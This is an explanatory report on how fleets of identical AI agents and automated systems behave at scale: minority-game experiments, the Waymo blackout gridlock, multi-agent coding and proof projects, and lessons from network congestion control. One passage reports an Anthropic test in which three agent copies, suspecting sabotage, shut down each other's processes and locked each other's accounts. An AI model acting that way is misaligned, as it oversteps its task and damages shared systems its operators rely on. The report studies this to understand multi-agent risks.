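Ten stronger agents benefit from the crowd's tendency to favor one option, but when there are fifty, they are the crowd, and the same reasoning puts most of them on the losing side.

To find the turning point, let f be the fraction of stronger agents. Each weaker agent tilts the vote towards A by an average of 2ε, and each stronger one tilts it towards B by 2q − 1. The two sides balance when 2ε(1 − f) = (2q − 1)f, so the advantage vanishes at

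f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1).

With the numbers above, the threshold is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25. Making the model more reliable lowers the threshold. At q = 0.9, the advantage disappears at a share of 0.2, and the loss beyond that point is 0.8 points per round instead of 0.6.

The table assumes herding, in which every stronger agent follows the same rule and ignores that the others do too. Chong and colleagues compare this with sharing, in which the stronger agents divide themselves between the sides as well as the game allows. With 50 stronger agents, 20 of the weaker ones are already on B, so there is room for about 30 more before B becomes the majority. Thirty then win and 20 lose, for an average score of +0.2. With 90 stronger agents, the average is only about +0.02. Beyond f*, the best possible score is 2ε(1 − f)/f, which doesn't depend on q, so a better model can't raise it.

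Private coin flips can turn herding into sharing, but only at the right rate. If each stronger agent ignores its own analysis with probability r and flips a coin instead, its tilt shrinks to (1 − r)(2q − 1). To keep B in the minority, r has to exceed about 22% when the stronger agents make up 30% of the population, 67% when they make up 50%, and 96% when they make up 90%. A fixed rate only changes the population share at which their advantage disappears. If every stronger agent flips a coin half the time, that share rises from 25% to 40%. An operator would therefore have to raise the rate as more copies joined, including copies run by competitors.

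### The 11-agent pilot

Chong and colleagues then tested these predictions with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the stronger model and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the weaker one. Eleven agents played 100 rounds, and the researchers analyzed the last 50. They ran each combination one to three times. In the table, the advantage is the stronger agents' average score per round minus the weaker agents'.

| Stronger agents out of 11 | Measured advantage | Herding predicts | Sharing predicts | Measured with private random numbers |
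|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| 2 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.23 | −0.04 |
| 3 | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.21 | +0.03 |
| 6 | −0.33 | −0.30 | +0.36 | −0.24 |

The results fit herding far better than sharing. Teams made entirely of the stronger model lost 0.40 points per agent per round and teams of the weaker model lost 0.26, while eleven agents choosing by coin flip would lose about 0.25.

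The threshold is much less certain. The researchers estimated ε as 0.039 and q as 0.737, which puts the threshold at a share of 0.14. The measured advantage vanished at about 0.13, but the 95% range for the prediction runs from 0.07 to 0.25, or from less than one agent to nearly three in a group of eleven. The lone stronger agent's advantage of 0.11 also has a standard error of 0.13, so it may not exist. It is also unclear whether Gemini 3.1 Pro was anticipating the weaker agents' choices. If its copies merely shared some rule unrelated to those choices, six of them would still score 0.28 below the weaker agents, because six out of eleven are a majority whichever side they favour.

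Giving every agent a private random number did not restore the advantage. The stronger agents' choices became less alike in groups with two or six of them, but barely changed in groups with three. Judging by the pattern of choices, the number determined only about a sixth of the stronger agents' moves. The weaker agents also received numbers and changed their play, which makes the effect harder to interpret. The loss was smaller with six stronger agents, but that result comes from a single run. Private numbers did help some models in the earlier experiment with two servers, so this failure may be specific to the model or the prompt.

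### Do mixed models cancel each other's mistakes?

Mixing models helps only as far as the models differ. In a large fleet divided equally among M models, the average correlation between two agents' choices is about

(correlation within a model) / M + (correlation between models) × (1 − 1/M).

If the correlation is 0.5 within each model and zero between models, using four models lowers the average correlation to about 0.13. If the correlation between models is 0.2 instead, the average is about 0.28, and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.2.

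*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* measured the correlation between models. Seven models made trades in 64 scenarios, and the researchers removed the part of each trade that simply responded to the gap between price and value. What remained had an average correlation of about 0.5 between different models. More capable pairs were more alike, while coming from the same company made no significant difference. Buying from several companies may therefore provide less variety than it appears to. (The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so the link with capability is less certain than the paper's statistics suggest.)

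Mixing models also can't balance traffic if they all favour the same road. Ezaki and colleagues didn't mix models in the road experiment, but under the warning every model and setting they tested favoured the busier road, with only 4% to 26% choosing the emptier one. If models kept choosing at these rates in a mixed group, no combination could put more than 26% on the emptier road, and the average trip would take at least 69 minutes.

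People did lean the other way. In another experiment, Ezaki and colleagues formed groups of 20 from people and GPT agents and gave them all the tip and warning.

| GPT agents out of 20 | People's average minutes | Agents' average minutes | Everyone's average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 |
| 10 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 61.9 |
| 15 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 |

With 15 agents in the group, people chose the emptier road 91% of the time. They seem to have learned this from their travel times, because they were poor at guessing how many players were AI agents. Their adjustment kept traffic much better balanced than in a group of 20 agents, but the people who chose for themselves got the benefit. Someone who sent an agent would have spent nearly twice as long on the road as they did.

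### Capacity for half the agents

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) combined mixed models with learning. Seven agents shared a resource whose capacity varied from one to six agents. They ran on six small models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, with two agents using the same model. Each model had at most 410 million parameters.

The models didn't reason about the problem. Each received a list of how many agents had tried to use the resource in recent rounds and predicted the next number. Johnson's program converted this prediction into x, the probability that the resource would have room. Each agent also had a disposition d between 0 and 1, and tried to use the resource with probability

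d × x + (1 − d) × (1 − x).

An agent with d = 1 follows its model's forecast, and one with d = 0 does the opposite. In the learning populations, agents adjusted d according to their results. In the most elaborate version, agents of similar disposition also formed groups, which Johnson calls tribes.

When C was less than about half of N, the simplest population exceeded capacity least often, and identical agents that learned did worst. When C was more than about half of N, mixed populations that learned did best and almost never exceeded capacity. Tribes helped only when places were scarce. With 15 agents, they cut overloads by 11.9 percentage points when there were six places but added 8.9 points when there were ten. The crossover stayed near half of N in groups of 7, 11 and 15 agents. Johnson concludes that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should run identical cheap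 software in all the cars, but that with five stations it should invest in varied models that learn.

The design gives a simpler explanation for much of this. Johnson describes the simplest population as identical language models without learning, but its agents never used a model's forecast. Each tried to use the resource with probability C/N, the rate at which average demand exactly equals capacity. They had this rate from the start, while the other agents couldn't calculate it because they didn't know C or N.

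The mixed populations that learned started with dispositions spread evenly from 0 to 1, which average ½. If all seven models make the same forecast x, the average probability of trying is ½x + ½(1 − x) = ½ for any x, so about half the agents will try, however many places there are. Learning can change this, but Johnson reports that with plentiful places and tribes, demand still averaged three or four agents. The table compares two groups of seven agents that decide by flipping weighted coins.

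| Places for seven agents | Overloads if each tries with probability C/7 | Overloads if each tries half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The columns cross between three and four places, as Johnson's populations did. With one place, Johnson's tribal population exceeded capacity 91.5% of the time, close to the 94% in the last column. The coin flips reproduce the main crossover without a language model, but they don't reproduce the effect of tribes. Overload rates are low at the bottom of the table, but with five places and an average of 3.5 attempts, about a third of the capacity goes unused.

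The result is therefore weak evidence that cheap identical software beats varied software when places are scarce. A fairer test would give the ratio C/N to every population or to none, and would count unused places as well as overloads.

### From seven agents to thousands

An operator needs to know the ratio of capacity to the number of agents, N, to use any remedy that sets how many agents choose an option, such as private coin flips, warning a fraction of agents, or a fixed rate of attempts. If the fleet doubles and capacity stays the same, the old settings send twice as many agents to an option as they should. Mixing models or hiding other agents' choices doesn't require the ratio, but these measures mainly make agents' choices less alike and don't ensure that the right number choose each option on average.

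Few of these experiments varied N while keeping the ratio fixed. In the road experiment, groups of 20 and 50 agents did about equally badly under the warning, averaging 96 and 95 minutes, but both groups were small. Hashemi and colleagues used groups of up to 1,440, but their agents shared nothing that could become congested. In the minority game, the threshold is less sharp in small groups: with 11 agents, the stronger model's predicted advantage fades gradually as its share grows, while with 101 it drops almost at once from full gain to full loss. A larger fleet could therefore lose its advantage with less warning.

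Random variation in demand also averages out better among thousands of agents than among seven. Suppose 7,000 independent agents share 2,000 places, the same ratio as seven agents and two places. If each agent tries to take one with probability 2/7, demand is usually within 2% of 2,000. Lowering the probability so that demand averages 1,900 leaves 5% of the places empty on average and reduces overloads to fewer than one round in 200. For seven agents to exceed capacity that rarely, they would have to leave about four fifths of their places empty.

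This works only if the agents choose independently. With the correlation of 0.1 from the earlier server example, demand would typically vary by about 1,000 agents, ten times the spare capacity.

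## What has happened when operators ran many instances of one system?

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulations and laboratory tests. Companies that run driverless cars or large teams of coding agents have had similar problems in practice, often because of a rule or tool that had worked well at a smaller scale.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked about two hours later, according to Smart Cities Dive. Traffic signals went dark on major roads. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 1,000 driverless cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*.

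A Waymo car treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, so it halts and then takes its turn. In uncertain cases, it also sends a question to a remote support team. The staff reply with advice about the safest action but don't drive the car, and the car normally goes ahead.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (23 December 2025) explains what went wrong. The company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that Saturday, but at some they first requested confirmation from staff. So many signals were dark at once that the requests spiked, the staff fell behind, and cars stood in the road waiting for answers.

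Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo robotaxis stopped in the middle of intersections with their hazard lights blinking, and other traffic had to swerve around them. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, points to images of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. When the city heard that cars were also blocking emergency vehicles, Mayor Daniel Lurie called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to be taken off the road immediately. Waymo suspended service that evening, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It resumed service on Sunday.

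Waymo's later account suggests that the backlog was the cause. Outside experts had first suspected that the blackout had cut the cellular link between the cars and the staff. Waymo had introduced the confirmation rule as a precaution during its early deployment, and the rule had worked in smaller outages. The company said it was refining the rule "to match our current scale" and sending every car information about regional outages, so that cars could cross dark signals more decisively.

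### How a fleet outgrows its support staff

The figures in this example are invented because Waymo's post doesn't give the number of requests, the number of staff or the length of the waits. Suppose ten remote staff each answer one request a minute, or 600 an hour in total. Suppose also that in a blackout, each moving car reaches a dark signal every ten minutes and requests confirmation at one signal in five, or 1.2 times an hour.

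A fleet of 100 cars then sends 120 requests an hour, which the staff can easily handle. With 500 cars, requests arrive as fast as the staff can answer them. In a larger fleet, a queue grows until enough cars are standing still, since a waiting car sends no new requests.

| Cars in the fleet | Requests per hour if no car had to wait | Cars moving | Cars waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
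| 100 | 120 | Nearly all | A few | About a minute |
| 1,000 | 1,200 | 500 | 500 | 50 minutes |
| 2,000 | 2,400 | 500 | 1,500 | 2.5 hours |

Beyond 500 cars, adding more increases the number standing in the street without increasing the number moving. The queue takes time to build, so a short outage would do much less damage. In the fleet of 1,000, about 350 cars would be waiting after one hour and 450 after two.

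Hiring staff in proportion to the fleet doesn't fix this by itself. One assistant per hundred cars can answer 60 questions an hour while those cars send 120, so half of even a small fleet would end up waiting. A large fleet is likely to have fewer assistants per car, because on an ordinary day its cars send questions independently and the total is steadier relative to the fleet's size. During a blackout the questions arrive together, and the fleet has too few assistants to answer them. A larger fleet also uses the same streets, so 500 stranded cars obstruct a city far more than 50 do.

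If the new outage information made cars request help at one dark signal in twenty instead of one in five, the same ten assistants could support 2,000 cars, four times as many as before, but there would still be a limit. The information would not help in an emergency that made every car request help at once for a different reason.

Smith suspected an overloaded request queue before Waymo confirmed the backlog. Smith also pointed out that a car whose request has been answered still can't move if the robotaxi in front of it is waiting for an answer. To clear such a jam, the staff may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent of the rest.

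### How much of the gridlock came from the rule?

Waymo attributes the citywide gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of dead signals, and says its delayed responses added to congestion on streets that were already overwhelmed. The company benefits from that explanation, but much of it is plausible. Police had to direct traffic by hand, officials advised residents to stay at home, and two rail systems cut service. The 7,000 crossings average about seven per car, so the fleet didn't simply halt at the first dark signal.

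Dead signals slow traffic by themselves, but the rule also left cars standing in intersections until somebody answered their messages. Elon Musk said that the blackout had not affected Tesla's robotaxis, which had human drivers on board who could decide for themselves without joining a queue. Waymo published no measure of how much its stopped cars delayed other traffic, so we can't separate the delay caused by the rule from the delay caused by the dead signals more exactly.

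In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, safety experts Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University and Missy Cummings of George Mason University said that operators should need further permits once their fleets pass a certain size, to show that they can handle large-scale failures. Waymo had more than 2,500 cars across all its cities at the time. Cummings also wanted rules on backup remote staff. The queue example suggests that a threshold based on fleet size alone would be too crude, because a well-staffed fleet of 2,000 could cope better than a thinly staffed fleet of 200, even though the smaller fleet would strand fewer cars.

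### Parked cars that honked at each other

Waymo had an earlier, milder problem in the summer of 2024. It had programmed its cars to honk when another vehicle backed towards them, to prevent low-speed collisions. This seldom happened on city streets, but in a San Francisco parking lot that Waymo used between trips, its cars kept manoeuvring around and honking at one another, sometimes at four in the morning, and woke the neighbours. The company changed the software to stop the honking in its own lots.

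The warning was useless in the lot because the car backing up had no driver to alert. Like the collision penalty that made robots stand still, the rule suited the lower density its designers had in mind.

### Sixteen agents and one bug

Teams of coding agents share a set of files. Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a project from early 2026 at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions for a processor. Carlini wanted it to compile Linux.

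With no lead agent, each copy chose its own next task and claimed it by adding a small text file to the shared project. If two copies claimed the same task, Git, the software that tracked changes, rejected the second claim and that copy had to choose again. This worked well while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, since every copy could take a different one.

The agents then turned to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which was a single enormous task. They all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so sixteen agents made no more progress than one would have. The claim files couldn't help because there was only one visible task to claim.

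Carlini's remedy used GCC, an established C compiler. Each test run compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to lie in that selection. Different agents got different selections and so found different bugs. The agents still had the same goal and model, but the random selection gave them different work, much as private random numbers separated the agents for some models in the experiment with two servers. Finding pairs of files that worked separately but failed together took a further technique.

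After two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000, the team had a 100,000-line compiler. It could build a working Linux for three types of processor and passed 99% of most compiler test suites. It still relied on GCC for one stage of starting up a PC, and the code it produced ran slower than GCC's did with all optimizations switched off. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler tools, compared it to "a competent textbook implementation" in a review quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Carlini did not run a single agent on the same budget, so the project doesn't show how much time the sixteen agents saved.

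### Twenty agents and one lock

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had more trouble with agents claiming tasks. Wilson Lin explains in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that Cursor's agents first coordinated through one shared file. An agent had to lock the file, check what the others were doing, claim a task and release the lock. Agents held the lock for too long or failed to release it, and some crashed while holding it. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three.

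The Universal Scalability Law from the swarm research can be used to estimate what more agents would have added. If waiting for the lock was the only loss, then 20 / (1 + 19a) = 2.5, so the contention parameter *a* is about 0.37. Forty agents would then have produced about 2.6 times the output of one agent, and no number of agents could have produced more than 2.7 times. Two agents with the same lock, though, would have produced about 1.5 times the output of one, which a developer might well accept.

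Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected an agent's change only if the file had been altered since that agent last read it. This removed much of the waiting, but with nobody in charge of the whole project, agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. The work went on for long periods without progress.

Dividing the instances into planners and workers succeeded. A planner breaks its part of the project into tasks and writes no code. It can appoint other planners for smaller parts. A worker takes one task, completes it in its own copy of the project and sends back a report. Workers don't message each other, so adding one doesn't give the others more messages to handle.

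Hundreds of workers used this system to write a web browser in about a week, producing more than a million lines of code. Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that they made about 1,000 commits (saved changes) an hour at the peak. Reaching this scale required removing two safeguards that sound sensible for a small team.

Cursor used an "integrator", an agent that checked and merged everybody's work. With hundreds of workers it became a bottleneck, and Cursor found that workers could resolve conflicts themselves. Cursor also required the code to be completely free of errors before every commit. A single typo then halted the whole system, while many agents left their own tasks and got in each other's way trying to fix it.

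An example with invented figures shows how the effect of a rule like that depends on the number of agents. Suppose one commit in a hundred introduces an error, and each error takes five minutes to fix. At ten commits an hour, the code is broken less than 1% of the time. At a thousand an hour, there are ten errors an hour, and at least one of them is unfixed about 57% of the time. If everyone has to stop whenever the code is broken, a small team loses almost no time, while a large one loses more than half its day. Cursor chose to tolerate a low, steady rate of errors, and Lin suggests a clean-up pass before each release.

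The agents also shared hardware. Cursor ran each team on one large machine, and hundreds of agents compiling the same project at once overloaded its disk. Splitting the browser into many self-contained packages reduced compile time, and output rose severalfold.

Counts of lines and commits measure activity, though, and are weak evidence of quality. Fortune (2026) called Cursor's systems buggy, incomplete and expensive to run for days or weeks. Lin says that the browser was never meant for outside use, and that some early faults came from vague instructions, which cost much more when a large team of agents follows them than when a single agent does.

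### A thousand agents on one proof

The largest of these teams worked on Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete version of the proof in which a computer checks every step. Dozens of agents, directed by one researcher, wrote it in 11 days.

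Early attempts failed because agents lost track of what the others had done. Anthropic then moved the project to Prove2Me, a platform designed largely at Columbia University, which keeps a map of every statement and the smaller statements it depends on. An agent can ask which pieces are ready to work on, and each piece has its own file, so agents don't edit the same file. People and agents can also search for earlier results instead of proving them again. The finished proof needed 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia research group.

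In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described a repeat of the first project with 1,000 agents, without the platform or the researcher. One agent led and the other 999 helped. The team received 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route, and 47 smaller results from the first project. The lead had to divide up the work, and nobody told the team how to do that.

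Hardware was again the first obstacle. When all the agents shared one machine, trouble began at about 100 agents, and more than half of the 100-agent runs had to stop or restart because they ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. The team therefore gave each agent its own small virtual machine. The agents claimed tasks and shared notes through a database built to accept many simultaneous changes, so they didn't have to remember to release locks, which Cursor's agents had often failed to do.

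| | First proof | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Text generated | About 6 billion tokens | A third as much |
| Length of proof | 13 million lines | A seventh as long |

The team finished about nine times as fast with at least ten times as many agents. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of team size, because the repeat also had a newer model and a head start from the 47 results. But it shows that a thousand copies of one model don't have to get in each other's way.

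Mathematical proof is close to an ideal task for a large team of agents. It divides into thousands of statements that agents can prove separately. A program also rejects any faulty proof before other agents build on it, and few other tasks can be checked as reliably.

### When the pieces depend on each other

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which 45 agents, working as a team with a shared forum, searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. In this kind of task, an agent that misses a flaw doesn't spoil the others' work. Agents running Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws as a team, using 27 million tokens. Separate agents, each assigned a section of code, found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the team's finds were outside the code assigned to the separate agents, and without those, the two approaches used a similar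 number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so running both was worthwhile.

Building a computer game is different because each part has to fit the others. Anthropic gave teams of 10 to 80 agents twelve hours to make an online fantasy game. As teams grew, they merged a smaller share of their proposed changes into the main version, and for two older models the share fell steeply. With 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes and Claude Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but most were never merged. Many conflicted with other changes, and the agents abandoned them.

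Two newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Sonnet 5 was the only model whose agents shared files and still merged most of their work. All the games were bad, even those made with fewer collisions.

Anthropic also tried telling the agents to form specialized teams, or to take assignments from one agent acting as chief executive. Neither made much difference, although dividing planners from workers had rescued Cursor's project. This may be because Cursor built the division into its system, so that workers could not talk to one another, whereas Anthropic only described the roles in the prompt. The tasks and models also differed, so it is still unclear why the results did.

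Some collisions happened because the copies were similar. In an early version of the game test, 30 agents started at the same moment, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work) called "mvp-game-loop".

In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. They soon wrote programs that sent requests up to 30 times a second. One run ended with 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs. At the top rate, about 22 programs would send that many requests in an hour. Constant requests are harmless when one agent has the system to itself, but here they became the main load on the system.

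Conflicting instructions can do as much damage with only three agents. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and did not mention the others. Each instruction would have been fine alone, but the copies assumed sabotage and began shutting down each other's processes and locking each other's accounts. With the newest model tested, Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

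### Does a team do better than one agent?

None of these projects gave the same budget to a single agent and to a team. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) did so for small teams in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, covering nine models and six kinds of task. Every arrangement had the same total number of steps, so each member of a team had fewer steps than a lone agent.

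The teams took four forms. Independent agents worked alone, and a final step joined their answers without checking them. Centralized teams had an orchestrator that assigned and reviewed the work. In decentralized teams the agents debated each other, and hybrid teams had both an orchestrator and direct contact between members. The table gives the average success rate of a single agent and the relative difference from that rate for the best and worst kinds of team.

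| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software faults | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

Crafting an object in Minecraft is harder to divide among agents than financial analysis, where one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. A single agent looked up the recipe for a stone wall, laid out the blocks and made the wall in three turns. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three separate agents, although only the crafting needed an agent, and used up its steps sending messages.

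Kim and colleagues conclude that using a team stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. Their results fit this only loosely. One kind of team did slightly better than a single agent on office tasks, where a single agent succeeds well over 45% of the time, and centralized teams did much worse on command-line tasks, where a single agent succeeds less than 45% of the time. With six tasks, it is hard to tell whether the results reflect a threshold or the peculiarities of each task. Across all tasks and kinds of team, teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent on average.

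The paper also reports that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra computing work caused by poor coordination, not the increase in failures. The teams' failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's.

The study tested at most four agents, and its newest models date from 2025, so its results don't show how a thousand current agents would perform. It also addressed a different question from the coding projects. Kim and colleagues split a fixed budget among more agents, while Cursor wanted to know whether ten times the computing would produce ten times the progress. A team can use a fixed budget inefficiently and still be the only way to finish a huge job in a week.

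According to Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a multi-agent system uses three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent for an equivalent task, because agents have to read the same background, exchange messages and summarize their results for each other. For agents that deal directly with users, *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) argues that whoever proposes a team should have to justify it.

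### Scale in Claude's constitution

Operators mostly changed the tools and the division of work. A developer can also address scale through the values it trains a model to have. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and it gives the number of conversations as one reason for strict honesty, which rules out even white lies. It says Claude talks with so many people that it is in "an unusually repeated game", so a lie that seems kind in one conversation can damage trust in all the others. That damage is an externality, like the delay one driver causes others in traffic, and the constitution asks each copy of Claude to take it into account.

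Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgment to fixed rules, because rules can produce bad results when they no longer serve their purpose. Waymo's confirmation rule is an example. They favour clear rules where mistakes would be very serious or where individual judgment may not be reliable enough. Copies of one model have the same judgment, so they make the same mistakes.

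## How can a rule be made to hold for numbers it was not tuned on?

Waymo's confirmation rule and Cursor's lock worked well at the scale their designers started with. Network engineers have dealt with this kind of scaling problem for half a century, because the same communication rules have to work whether five machines are sending or five thousand.

### A shared radio channel

Suppose N stations share a radio channel divided into short time slots. A message gets through only if exactly one station sends in a slot, because simultaneous signals collide and become unreadable. The stations always have something to send but don't know each other's plans, so each sends with probability p in every slot.

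A given station gets through if it sends and the other N − 1 stay silent, which has probability p(1 − p)^(N − 1). Any of the N stations can be the one that succeeds, so the useful fraction of slots is

Np(1 − p)^(N − 1).

| Stations | Useful slots, p = 0.2 | Useful slots, p = 0.02 | Useful slots, p = 1/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 4% | 50% |
| 5 | 41% | 9% | 41% |
| 10 | 27% | 17% | 39% |
| 20 | 6% | 27% | 38% |
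| 50 | 0.02% | 37% | 37% |

An engineer who tunes p in a trial with five stations will choose 0.2, the best value for that number. With 50 stations, an average of ten send in each slot, and only about one slot in 5,600 is useful. Resetting p to 1/50 raises the useful share to 37% of slots, but if only two stations are left, it leaves the channel empty 96% of the time.

### Random back-off

The best p is always 1/N, but stations come and go, and counting them takes messages too. Stations can listen instead. For any large N, setting p to 1/N leaves about 37% of slots empty, 37% useful and 26% with a collision. More collisions than that mean p is too high, and more empty slots mean it is too low.

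Each station can raise p, its probability of transmitting in a slot, by 10% after an empty slot and cut it by 12% after a collision. The increases and cuts balance only when p is close to 1/N, where N is the number of stations. If 50 stations start with p at 0.2, nearly every slot contains a collision, and p falls to about the right level within a few dozen slots.

Classic Ethernet, the standard for wired office networks, used a cruder method that required a station to detect only its own collisions. After the first collision, the station waited for 0 or 1 slots, chosen at random. After the second it chose from 0 to 3, after the third from 0 to 7, and so on. On a quiet network, stations seldom got past the first step, while on a busy one, repeated collisions soon spread out their retries. The waits had to be random because two stations that both waited four slots would collide again. Copies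 of a language model need private random numbers for the same reason.

Ethernet stopped doubling the back-off range at 1,024 slots, which was enough for hundreds of stations but too few for tens of thousands. Back-off therefore works for a wide but limited range of numbers of stations. Like back-off, marginal-cost tolls, difference rewards and self-adjusting prices respond to current crowding, so they carry over to new numbers of agents better than fixed penalties do.

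### The congestion collapse of 1986

In October 1986, the data rate between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California's Berkeley campus, a few hundred metres apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Routers were discarding packets (small blocks of data) because their buffers were full, and the senders sent them again. Resending is sensible when a packet occasionally goes missing, but with everybody's packets going missing, the duplicates kept the buffers full.

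In 1988, Van Jacobson, a researcher at the laboratory, published a remedy in which senders treat a lost packet as a sign of congestion and slow down. As WITest Lab's *TCP congestion control* explains, each sender has a congestion window, which limits how many packets it may have in transit without confirmation that they arrived. In the basic version, the window grows by one packet per round trip when no packets are lost and halves after a loss. Engineers call this additive increase with multiplicative decrease.

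Dah-Ming Chiu and Raj Jain showed in 1989 why increasing by a fixed amount and cutting by a fixed fraction leads to equal shares. Suppose a link carries 100 packets per round trip, and two senders have windows of 80 and 20. Adding one packet to each leaves the gap between them at 60, but halving both windows cuts it to 30. The next two cuts reduce it to 15 and then 7.5. If senders instead added and subtracted fixed amounts, the gap would stay at 60. If they multiplied in both directions, one would always keep four times as much as the other. The argument holds for any pair of senders that slow down at the same time, however many others there are, so no sender has to know the total.

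The number of senders, N, still matters when it is very small or very large. Together, the senders add N packets per round trip. If a link carries 100 packets per round trip and the senders cut their total to 50, two senders take 25 round trips to fill it again, and 50 senders take one. With 200 senders, a fair share is half a packet per round trip, which is less than the smallest possible window. Senders then rely mostly on timers whose waits double after each failure, as in Ethernet.

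### A score that leads to 50% loss

Dong, Li and colleagues (2014), in *PCC*, designed a sender that tries slightly higher and lower rates and moves towards whichever scores better. Their starting point was a natural score, the rate of packets delivered minus the rate of packets lost. With x as the sending rate and L as the fraction lost, the score is

x(1 − L) − xL = x(1 − 2L).

They rejected it because loss approaches 50% as senders multiply. To see why, suppose the link can carry C packets per second and the senders together send S, so that L = 1 − C/S when S is above C. Each sender's score is then x(2C/S − 1). Raising x increases the score until 2C/S − 1 equals 2Cx/S². If all N senders are alike, x is S/N, which gives S = 2C(1 − 1/N) and

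L = (N − 2) / (2(N − 1)).

| Senders | Packets lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 10 | 44% |
| 100 | 49.5% |

This objective works perfectly with two senders, but with a hundred, a sender that speeds up bears only about a hundredth of the extra loss, so they all send far too much.

To fix this, Dong and colleagues multiplied the delivery term by a factor that stays near 1 while loss is low and drops steeply towards zero once loss passes 5%. This caps loss at about 5% however many senders there are. But their proof that the senders have a unique, fair equilibrium requires the steepness of the drop to be at least 100 or 2.2(N − 1), whichever is larger. A steepness of 100 is enough for up to 46 senders, but a thousand senders need about 2,200. The designer therefore has to know an upper limit on N, which is much easier to find out than N itself.

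### Training on one range and testing on another

In *An Experimental Study of the Learnability of Congestion Control* (2014), Sivaraman, Winstein and colleagues measured what happens when the designer guesses the range of sender numbers wrongly. They used a program that searches for good congestion rules by simulating them, which usually took about a year of processor time per rule. They produced five rules for a 15-megabit link, tuned for 1–2, 1–10, 1–20, 1–50 and 1–100 senders, and tested each with 1 to 100 senders.

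The rule tuned for 1–2 senders failed badly with 100. It built up long queues on a link with unlimited buffers, and on one with ordinary buffers, so many packets were lost that senders transmitted more repeats than new packets, much as in 1986. The rule tuned for 1–100 senders came close to an ideal central controller over most of the range. With only a few senders it left capacity unused, because a sender that may be sharing the link with many others has to take up spare capacity slowly, while one that is usually alone should take it immediately.

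Training a rule for a wide range of link speeds reduced its performance much less. One rule was trained on speeds from 1 to 1,000 megabits per second, and another only on 22 to 44. Between 22 and 44, the first rule's throughput was within 3% of the second's, but its queueing delay was 46% higher. A little variety in training was enough for a rule to handle a wide range of network delays. A rule trained only at 150 milliseconds did badly below 50, but one trained between 145 and 155 worked from 1 to 300.

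Varying the link speed changes the capacity per sender while the number of senders, N, stays at two. Adding senders to a link of fixed speed changes both N and the capacity per sender. The loss is larger in the second case, which suggests that N has an effect beyond reducing each sender's capacity. This is probably because all the senders react to the same spare capacity, so a hundred small increases add up to a large one. All of these results come from simulations, and the search program may have missed better rules.

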